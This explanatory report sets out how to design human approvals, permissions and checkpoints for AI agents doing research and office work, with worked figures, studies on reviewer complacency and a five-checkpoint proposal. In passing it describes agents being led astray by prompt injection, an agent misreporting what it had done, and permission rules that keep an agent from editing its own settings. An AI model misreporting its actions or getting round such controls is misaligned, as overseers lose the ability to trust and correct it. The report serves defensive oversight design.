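Here N is the number of consequential actions the agent proposes, such as saving a file or posting a message, and q is the share of them that are wrong. The permissions let through a share r of the wrong actions, and the reviewer approves a share m of those.

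Suppose a job involves 20 consequential actions and the permissions stop half of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the manager approves 40% of the remaining wrong actions, about as often as Yan's participants approved overreach when they decided on every action.

| Set-up | q | r | m | Harmful actions per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with approvals | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Better model with approvals | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
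| Better model without approvals | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weaker model with approvals and tighter permissions | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

With these numbers, the better model does less harm without any approvals than the weaker model does with them. For the weaker model to match it through approvals alone, the manager would have to catch 92% of the wrong actions that reach her instead of 60%. Tighter permissions could have the same effect if they stopped 90% of wrong actions instead of half. That may be realistic for an agent that needs only one folder and one Slack channel, but tight permissions also block useful work, which the formula doesn't account for.

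In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, safeguards only sometimes closed the gap between weaker and stronger models. Added checks closed it between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol remained far more vulnerable than Anthropic's latest models even with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

### One irreversible mistake

The formula counts a misnamed file and a deleted customer database as one harmful action each. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both get 80% of tasks right. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. They argue that a less accurate agent can be the better choice if all its failures are mild.

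Suppose the weaker model has no tool that can delete or send anything. It causes an average of 0.2 harmful actions per job, and each takes 10 minutes to repair, so the average repair time is 2 minutes per job. The better model causes only 0.04 harmful actions per job, but it can delete records, and one in 50 of its harmful actions destroys a file that takes 100 hours to reconstruct. If the others take 10 minutes each, its average repair time is about 5.2 minutes per job, so the weaker model now requires less repair time. Removing the better model's deletion tool would reduce its average to 0.4 minutes, the lowest of the three.

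The manager would struggle to learn this from experience. The better model would destroy a file about once in 1,250 jobs, so she would have a 45% chance of seeing no destroyed files in 1,000 jobs.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Experiments on visual search suggest that changing the model can also change the reviewer's behaviour, which multiplying the four numbers ignores. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as weapons are in luggage scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more.

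Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people's ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change when targets became rare, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift wasn't reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, a bored reviewer may not take in the approval prompt at all.

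Approving a Slack message is a different task from searching a scan, and the effect may be smaller in an office. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and the manager seldom gets that feedback. Small studies also reported the largest shifts, so the average may be too high.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a similar result, in which people monitoring an automated system caught more of its failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

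This effect could cancel part of the better model's advantage. If the manager approved 80% of its wrong actions instead of 40%, it would cause 0.08 harmful actions per job instead of 0.04, still well below the weaker model's 0.2. Even if she approved all of them, it would cause 0.1, so the weaker model would cause fewer harmful actions only if she caught more than 80% of its wrong ones.

### When checking less is sensible

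A reviewer may also check a better model's work less because checking is no longer worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* calculates when this happens for a reviewer who knows how often drafts are wrong and chooses how long to check each one. In its example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5/(600 − 10)).

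Above that threshold, the best checking time shrinks as the model improves, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. With a model that gets 5% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should spend about nine minutes on each draft and would miss 17% of the bad ones. With a model that gets 1% wrong, she should spend less than a minute on each and would miss 85%. If she could find errors twice as fast, about half as many would get through.

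The exact result depends on how quickly people find errors, and the share of errors that gets through changes slightly under other assumptions. The paper's simulated reviewers also tended to check nearly everything or almost nothing, instead of adjusting gradually. Still, the calculation shows that a higher approval rate for wrong actions isn't always due to carelessness.

### More prompts and more reviewers

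A weaker model can also wear out the manager who reviews its actions, because it may retry failed steps or take a roundabout route and so send more requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests can make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. If the weaker model proposed 30 actions instead of 20 and the manager approved 60% of the wrong ones instead of 40%, harmful actions would rise from 0.2 to 0.45 per job.

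Frequent mistakes may keep a user alert or make her more cautious about granting access. In a user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. A weaker model could therefore end up with tighter permissions than a better one that its user trusts.

Permissions may also affect how people approve actions. When overreach still required approval, Yan's participants with standing rules approved it at a higher rate than those who decided on every action. If the rates had been the same, about 39% of the overreach faced by participants with standing rules would have run, instead of 60%.

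Adding reviewers isn't a reliable fix either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, except in a condition where only 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of wrong actions, a majority vote misses about 65%. Letting any one reviewer block an action would cut misses to 22% but also stop more correct actions.

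No published study appears to have varied the model, the permissions and the approvals together. Rabanser and colleagues varied the model, and Yan varied the permission design but used a scripted agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) varied only the approval screen, testing four versions on 80 volunteers. An experiment with two options for each of the three would need eight combinations, but if 1% of actions were wrong, each participant would have to review hundreds of actions to see a few errors.

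### When the reviewer makes things worse

Research on people working with AI raises another doubt about adding approvals. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

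Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that combining people and AI helped when people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, splitting the work into separate parts was associated with better results, but may not have caused them. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data for that analysis, with only small checks by the researchers, and the results varied widely between experiments.

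A reviewer who can only allow or refuse actions can't add a harmful one, but she can refuse correct ones. Yan's participants refused about 6% of necessary actions when they decided on every action. At that rate, the manager would refuse about four correct actions for each harmful one she stopped if she used the weaker model, and about 20 if she used the better one. As the model improves, the same approvals prevent less harm but interrupt almost as much good work.

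### What the safeguards can't replace

Blocking a wrong action doesn't make the agent take the right one, so permissions don't raise its chance of getting every step of a long job right. Approvals raise that chance only if the agent responds to a refusal with a correct alternative.

Tighter permissions also can't correct errors in a report. An agent that can only read one folder and save one draft can still present a 12% growth forecast as last year's result. If 5% of an agent's factual claims are wrong, a report with 40 of them will contain two errors on average, however tightly the manager restricts the tools. She can reduce that number by using a better model or better sources, or by checking the claims.

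Approval adds little if the reviewer can't judge the agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

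Even expert reviewers can miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Human review can raise reliability when people can recognise errors, but the amount of review needed is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A model can also be too weak to be worth supervising. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an automated aid may leave people worse off than no aid if it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time.

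### Working without a reviewer

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more independently an agent works, the more reliable it must be. A mistake may be only an annoyance if a person reviews each result before it takes effect, but without that review it takes effect directly. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without review.

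In the formula, removing the reviewer raises m from 0.4 to 1, so the weaker model's harm rises from 0.2 to 0.5 actions per job. With the same permissions, the share of wrong actions would have to fall from 5% to 2% to bring harm back to 0.2. Their argument assumes, however, that the reviewer is an effective safeguard. If the reviewer approved 86% of wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the agent would need to be almost as reliable with a reviewer as without one to keep harm at 0.2.

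Developers often limit how much agents do on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Establishing that an agent can work without review takes a lot of checking. For the earlier example, *Counting the Bandages* calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are wrong. At ten customer briefs a week, that would take the manager about eight months, and she would have to start again if she changed the model.

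## How should checkpoints be designed for research and knowledge work?

A checkpoint is worth adding when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time spent on the review. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has misread the sales manager's question. She would notice a misreading in the agent's plan 70% of the time, and if nobody noticed it until the end, she would lose 90 minutes to rework. Reviewing the plan saves an average of 6.3 minutes of rework (0.1 × 0.7 × 90), so a five-minute review is only just worthwhile.

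All three numbers matter. If she noticed only half of the misread questions, the review would save 4.5 minutes and take five. If redoing the job took only 20 minutes, the review would save 1.4 minutes, and she would do better to have the agent restate the question in one sentence. The loss should include only what the checkpoint prevents. If she would spot the mistake in the draft anyway, the loss is the work done between the plan and the draft, not the harm from sending a client the wrong report.

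She can estimate the chance of a misread question from her past plans. If three of the last 40 were wrong, the rate is 7.5%, slightly below the 7.9% at which a five-minute review breaks even. But with such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the rule is more useful for ruling out checkpoints that clearly waste time than for deciding close cases.

### Actions that can't be undone

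Irreversible actions should require human approval even when errors are rare. Suppose an email that sends confidential prices to the wrong company would take 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, to fix. A one-minute check that catches 70% of such mistakes saves time overall if more than one email in 8,400 contains one. To be confident that the true rate was lower, the manager would need a record of about 25,000 emails without a mistake. She will never have a record that long, so the harness should always stop for approval before sending such an email.

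*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a harness that first blocks actions a rule forbids, then runs those a rule allows, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on whether an action is reversible and how much damage it could do. This is design advice, not an experimental result.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system with similar rules, in which agents build and run large scientific computations at three levels of independence. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent acts but needs permission for riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without asking, but the developers haven't moved any kind of action to that level.

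By default, the agent can read anything relevant and edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking for approval. Writing anywhere else in the home folder always needs approval, because the agent could otherwise change the settings that control its own permissions. Submitting a computation to the shared computers also needs approval every time, even if the user has turned off approval prompts for routine commands.

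In one case, an agent was rebuilding the software that produced images of the black hole M87. Two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval, tested them and submitted the job again. All 55 parts of the third run succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages. Requiring approval evidently still allowed a quick repair. However, Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and most users so far have been the system's developers and their collaborators. The researchers also did not compare these settings with others or measure how many bad actions users caught.

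### Why one review at the end isn't enough

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use three commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually checked the steps one by one from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first error, then waited while it redid everything after that point.

The researchers used this pattern to build a model for choosing, after each step, whether the agent should continue or ask for a check. Each check takes time, but a long gap between checks leaves more steps to search and redo. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. Each step can have its own chance of success, so a step that often fails can get its own check.

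Forty-eight people then tried both approaches on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished about 14% faster on average with checks along the way, and 39 of them preferred having the checks. The agents were simulated, with errors and running times fixed in advance.

The model is poorly suited to research reports because it assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, that the user always recognises an error, and that a correct result at one step means all earlier steps were correct. A draft can be well written even if the search behind it was poor, so research needs checkpoints that show the reviewer different material, rather than more frequent checks of the same document.

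### Five checkpoints

The sequence below is a proposal based on the errors described earlier. It is untested as a whole.

| Checkpoint | Trigger | What the reviewer sees | What to check | Tools allowed until the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | Before the main search | The question in the agent's words, its assumptions, steps and intended sources | Whether the answer would be useful | Web search, saving notes in the project folder |
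| Source list | Before the agent extracts claims | Each source's author, date and type, the searches used, and rejected sources | Missing, weak or outdated sources | Reading saved copies of approved sources, saving notes |
| Claims and evidence | Before the agent writes the draft | Each claim beside its source passage, and the inputs to each calculation | Whether the passage supports the claim as worded | Writing one draft file from approved claims |
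| Draft | When the text is complete | The whole document, with new or altered claims marked | Conclusions, omissions and confidential details | Converting the file, preparing an unsent message |
| Release | Before a document or message goes to anyone else | The exact recipients, text and attachments | The right people and the right version | Sending that message once |

Before the plan is approved, the agent needs only read access to the material the user supplies. OpenWorker's plan mode suits this stage, provided the user connects only that material. "Release" means sending work to other people, but using a remote model or searching the web sends some data out much earlier. The user therefore has to decide before the first checkpoint what the agent may read.

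At each checkpoint, the reviewer should be able to approve, edit, or reject with a reason. Most harnesses offer fewer options. In the design analysis by Wang and colleagues, they most commonly let users allow or refuse an action and have the answer remembered. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also let users edit an action before approving it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that reviewers specify whether a rejection applies to one action or to the whole approach. For example, a reviewer who rejects an article should say whether the agent should avoid only that article or all articles by companies that sell the product.

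The **question and plan** checkpoint has the most research behind it, although little of that research measures how many errors it prevents. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat or request a new plan, and no step runs until they accept the plan. If the agent later needs a different plan, it has to get approval again.

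*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to buy a laptop charger. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger. The request is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask a question, but the user can correct the plan in seconds. The paper presents the benefits of such corrections as hypotheses. Its benchmark scores for the agent working alone can't test these hypotheses, because no user was there to improve the plan.

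Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a scientist's working document and lets the scientist and the agent divide the steps. This could suit a literature review in which the scientist wants to choose the key papers and have the agent summarise them.

Mistral's office agent, Work, takes a lighter approach. It often asks clarifying questions first, but according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, there is no plan to approve. Work starts immediately and shows its steps as it goes, so the user has to watch to catch mistakes. Clarifying questions can help even without plan approval. Wang and colleagues cite a study of vague software tasks in which letting the agent ask the user questions raised task success by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask.

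At the source list checkpoint, the reviewer can correct the search, for example by adding a paper she knows, removing a weak source, or rejecting the list because every search used the same narrow term. She should also see the sources the agent rejected, in case it discarded something important. No study cited here has measured how often people notice a missing source when they review these lists.

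The **claims and evidence** checkpoint will usually take the longest. The agent should save an exact passage for each claim, and the harness should confirm that the passage appears in the saved source. This text match would catch invented quotations without any work from the reviewer. She would still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim and, if it doesn't fully support it, correct the wording or reject the claim.

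A reviewer who can't check everything should read the claims on which the conclusion depends and a random sample of the others. Suppose four of 40 claims are wrong and she checks ten at random. If she recognises every error she sees, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one, but on average she will correct only one of the four. The sample is therefore useful as a test of the whole set. If it contains an error, the agent should redo the set or the reviewer should check the rest.

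At the **draft** checkpoint, the reviewer looks for problems that a list of claims can't show, such as an overstated conclusion or a missing objection. She can fix small problems herself, which is often quicker than explaining them. In two of the document-processing trials that Zhou and colleagues observed, people chose to download the file and correct it by hand.

The release checkpoint should be short because the earlier ones have covered the content. The reviewer confirms who will receive what, changes a recipient if necessary, or refuses to send. Each approval covers one message, and the harness then removes the permission to send.

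Removing permissions between stages also limits the damage from prompt injection, because the agent can't email anyone while it is reading strangers' web pages. But a hidden instruction could remain in the conversation, so the release stage should start in a fresh session with only the approved file. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 systems supported narrowing permissions at all, so users may have to change them by hand.

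### What an approval prompt should show

An informative prompt describes the effect of an action, not the command that produces it.

| Uninformative prompt | Informative prompt |
|---|---|
| Run `python3 update.py`? | Change 14 prices in `prices.xlsx`. The old and new prices are listed below. You can restore the earlier version. |
| Save `brief.docx`? | Change two sentences on page 2 and remove one citation. The old and new text are side by side below. |
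| Send email? | Send the two-page brief to Julia Keller at Hartmann, with nobody copied in. You can't recall it. |
| Accept claim 7? | Claim 7 and the passage that supports it are side by side below. |

The harness should build the approval prompt from the tool call and the files, not from the agent's description of them. When Zhou and colleagues watched people use agents, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it had done. In one case, the agent's list of steps included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

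If a harness can't predict what a command will do, it can keep the changes separate from the real files and list them before applying them, as YoloFS does. For a message or a payment, the exact recipient and content matter most. Mistral tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they continue, and warns that pressing the stop button may be too late once an action has reached an outside service.

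Current approval prompts often lack this information. File comparisons and plans were among the most informative displays that Wang and colleagues examined, but systems used them for less common kinds of approval. The usual prompt covered a single command and showed little beyond its text.

Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. This advice comes from interviews and a survey, so it still needs testing. A simple "reversible" label could mislead. Restoring an old price in a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't undo a decision that a colleague made based on the wrong price. The approval prompt should state what can be restored and for how long.

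Improving a display doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* first studied twelve employees of a large technology company as they ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could read a summary of the plan, open the actions under each step and view screenshots for many of those actions. As described earlier, a later, improved interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Browser security warnings are a more hopeful precedent. Wang and colleagues report that people heeded them much more often after designers simplified the language, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic.

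### Waiting, batching and later changes

If the reviewer doesn't answer, the agent should wait. A harness that treats an hour of silence as approval would send an email that nobody had reviewed. The agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and the harness can send a reminder or keep the request somewhere convenient, as OpenWorker's Inbox does. For a job with a deadline, the user should decide in advance what happens if she is away, and not sending is the safe choice.

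Batching approvals saves the reviewer's attention when the items are similar and don't depend on one another. Fifteen sources are easier to judge on one screen than in fifteen separate prompts, because the reviewer can see that ten of them come from the same company. She should still be able to reject one item without rejecting them all. A batch shouldn't combine a calculation with the email that reports its result. Each irreversible action needs its own prompt.

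The harness can also avoid many low-value approval prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when actions inside a sandbox could run without approval. RTBAS, a research system, prompted users only about actions it classified as risky. In a controlled experiment, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

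An approval should apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw. If the agent later changes the text, attachment or recipient, the harness should cancel the approval and ask again. It can detect changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes when the file does. The new prompt should show only the differences, so the second review may take a few seconds. Converting a document to PDF also changes the fingerprint, but software can compare the text in both files and ask for another review only if the text differs.

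A change can affect earlier approvals too. If the reviewer removes a source after approving the claims, every claim that relied on it should go back to her for review. If she changes the question, she will probably need to review the source list again. These rules follow from what each approval covers, but they could produce so many repeat prompts that reviewers stop reading them. An office should count the repeat prompts during a trial.

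### A literature brief for a client

Suppose Julia Keller, Hartmann's operations director, asks the sales manager for a two-page brief on what published research has found about predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to repair machines before they fail. The manager creates an empty project folder and gives the agent no access to customer notes, prices or email, because the agent needs only public sources.

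The agent's first plan compares commercial products. The manager changes the question to whether predictive maintenance reduces unplanned stoppages in factories, then approves the revised plan. The agent can now search the web and save files in the project folder.

The agent returns with 14 sources. Three are by companies that sell the sensors, so she removes two and asks for the original study behind the third company's figures. The agent adds that study, and the harness highlights it so she doesn't have to reread the other 12. She approves the 13 sources. The harness then turns off web access and leaves the agent with saved copies, so they both work from the same text.

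The agent next lists 18 claims beside their source passages. One claim is that predictive maintenance cuts stoppages by 30%, but the passage describes a simulation in which it could cut them by up to 30%. She corrects the wording and approves the list. The agent may now write only to one draft file.

The draft ends with a recommendation that Hartmann install the system. She rejects that conclusion because all the studies were of much larger factories, and she tells the agent so. The agent rewrites two sentences, the harness shows her the change, and she approves the new version.

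For the release, a fresh session receives only the approved brief and Keller's contact details. The agent drafts an email but copies Keller's former colleague, who now works for a competitor. The manager removes him. Because the recipients have changed, the harness shows a new approval prompt with the final recipient list and the approved attachment. She allows one send, and the harness then disables the email tool.

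The table applies the placement rule to this job. The figures are assumptions, and the losses are in minutes.

| Checkpoint | Chance of a serious error | Share caught | Loss if missed | Average saving | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | 10% | 70% | 90 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Source list | 20% | 50% | 60 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claims and evidence | 50% | 70% | 120 | 42.0 | 36 |
| Draft | 30% | 60% | 60 | 10.8 | 10 |
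| Release | 1% | 80% | 6,000 | 48.0 | 2 |

The reviews take a total of 58 minutes, so if the manager could write an equally good brief in an hour, the agent would save her almost no time. She could shorten the longest review by checking only the claims that support the conclusion. For an informal summary only she will read, she might keep just the plan review and check a few claims. If she emails only one brief a month, the simplest release checkpoint is to give the agent no email tool and send the message herself.

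### Testing with planted errors

The table's figures for the share of errors caught are guesses until someone measures them. A colleague can do this by planting errors in otherwise correct work and counting how many the manager finds. The manager should know that a test is under way, but not which items contain errors.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. A plan might answer a slightly different question, or a source list might omit an important study. A claim might present a forecast as a result, or cite an article that is on the right topic but doesn't support it. A draft might drop "may" from its conclusion. The release test might use an old attachment or a recipient with a similar name. For that test, the harness should be connected to a test account so that no message reaches a client. The colleague should keep a list of every planted error and remove them all before anyone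 uses the work.

The catch rate, false alarm rate and review time matter at each checkpoint. Suppose the manager reviews 20 plans with a planted error and 20 correct ones, and spends five minutes on each. If she rejects 14 of the faulty plans and two of the correct ones, her catch rate is 70% and her false alarm rate is 10%.

False alarms reduce the value of a checkpoint. In normal use, nine plans in ten are correct. If the reviewer wrongly flags one in ten of those, and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, false alarms add an average of 0.9 minutes per plan (0.9 × 0.1 × 10). The plan review then takes 5.9 minutes and saves 6.3, a net saving of only 0.4 minutes per plan.

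Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Catching 14 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%, which means the review could save 4.1 to 7.9 minutes before subtracting the time it takes up. Narrowing the margin to about ten percentage points either way would take around 80 planted errors. The rough estimate is enough for the release check, where a two-minute review would be worth the time even at a catch rate of 4%.

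The test also probably overstates how well the reviewer catches errors, because half of the plans contain errors and people tend to miss more when errors are rare. A more realistic test would have one planted error in every 20 items of ordinary work, but it would then take 400 items to test the reviewer on 20 errors. An office could run the quick test first and add a few planted errors to normal work each month.

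Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the manager catches 70% of the planted errors and finds seven real ones in the same material, there were probably about ten real errors, so about three remain. This assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder, so the colleague should plant mistakes the agent has actually made.

The harness needs its own test. A tester should change a file after approval and confirm that the harness requires approval again. The tester should also leave an approval prompt unanswered overnight and have the agent request a tool that the current stage forbids, confirming that the harness runs nothing in either case. The harness should pass these tests every time, although reviewers can't be expected to catch every error.

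All of these tests should be repeated after a change of model, using the old planted errors and some of the new model's own mistakes. PegasusAI Studio collects evidence during normal use by asking the user, after a failed job has run again, whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues plan to use the answers to decide which actions can run without approval, but they had no results to report by November 2026.

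If a new model misread only 3% of questions, the manager's plan review would save 1.9 minutes instead of 6.3. She could replace it with a one-sentence restatement of the question and spend the time checking claims. She would still keep the check before an email leaves the company, because a few months of good results can't rule out a one-in-8,400 mistake.
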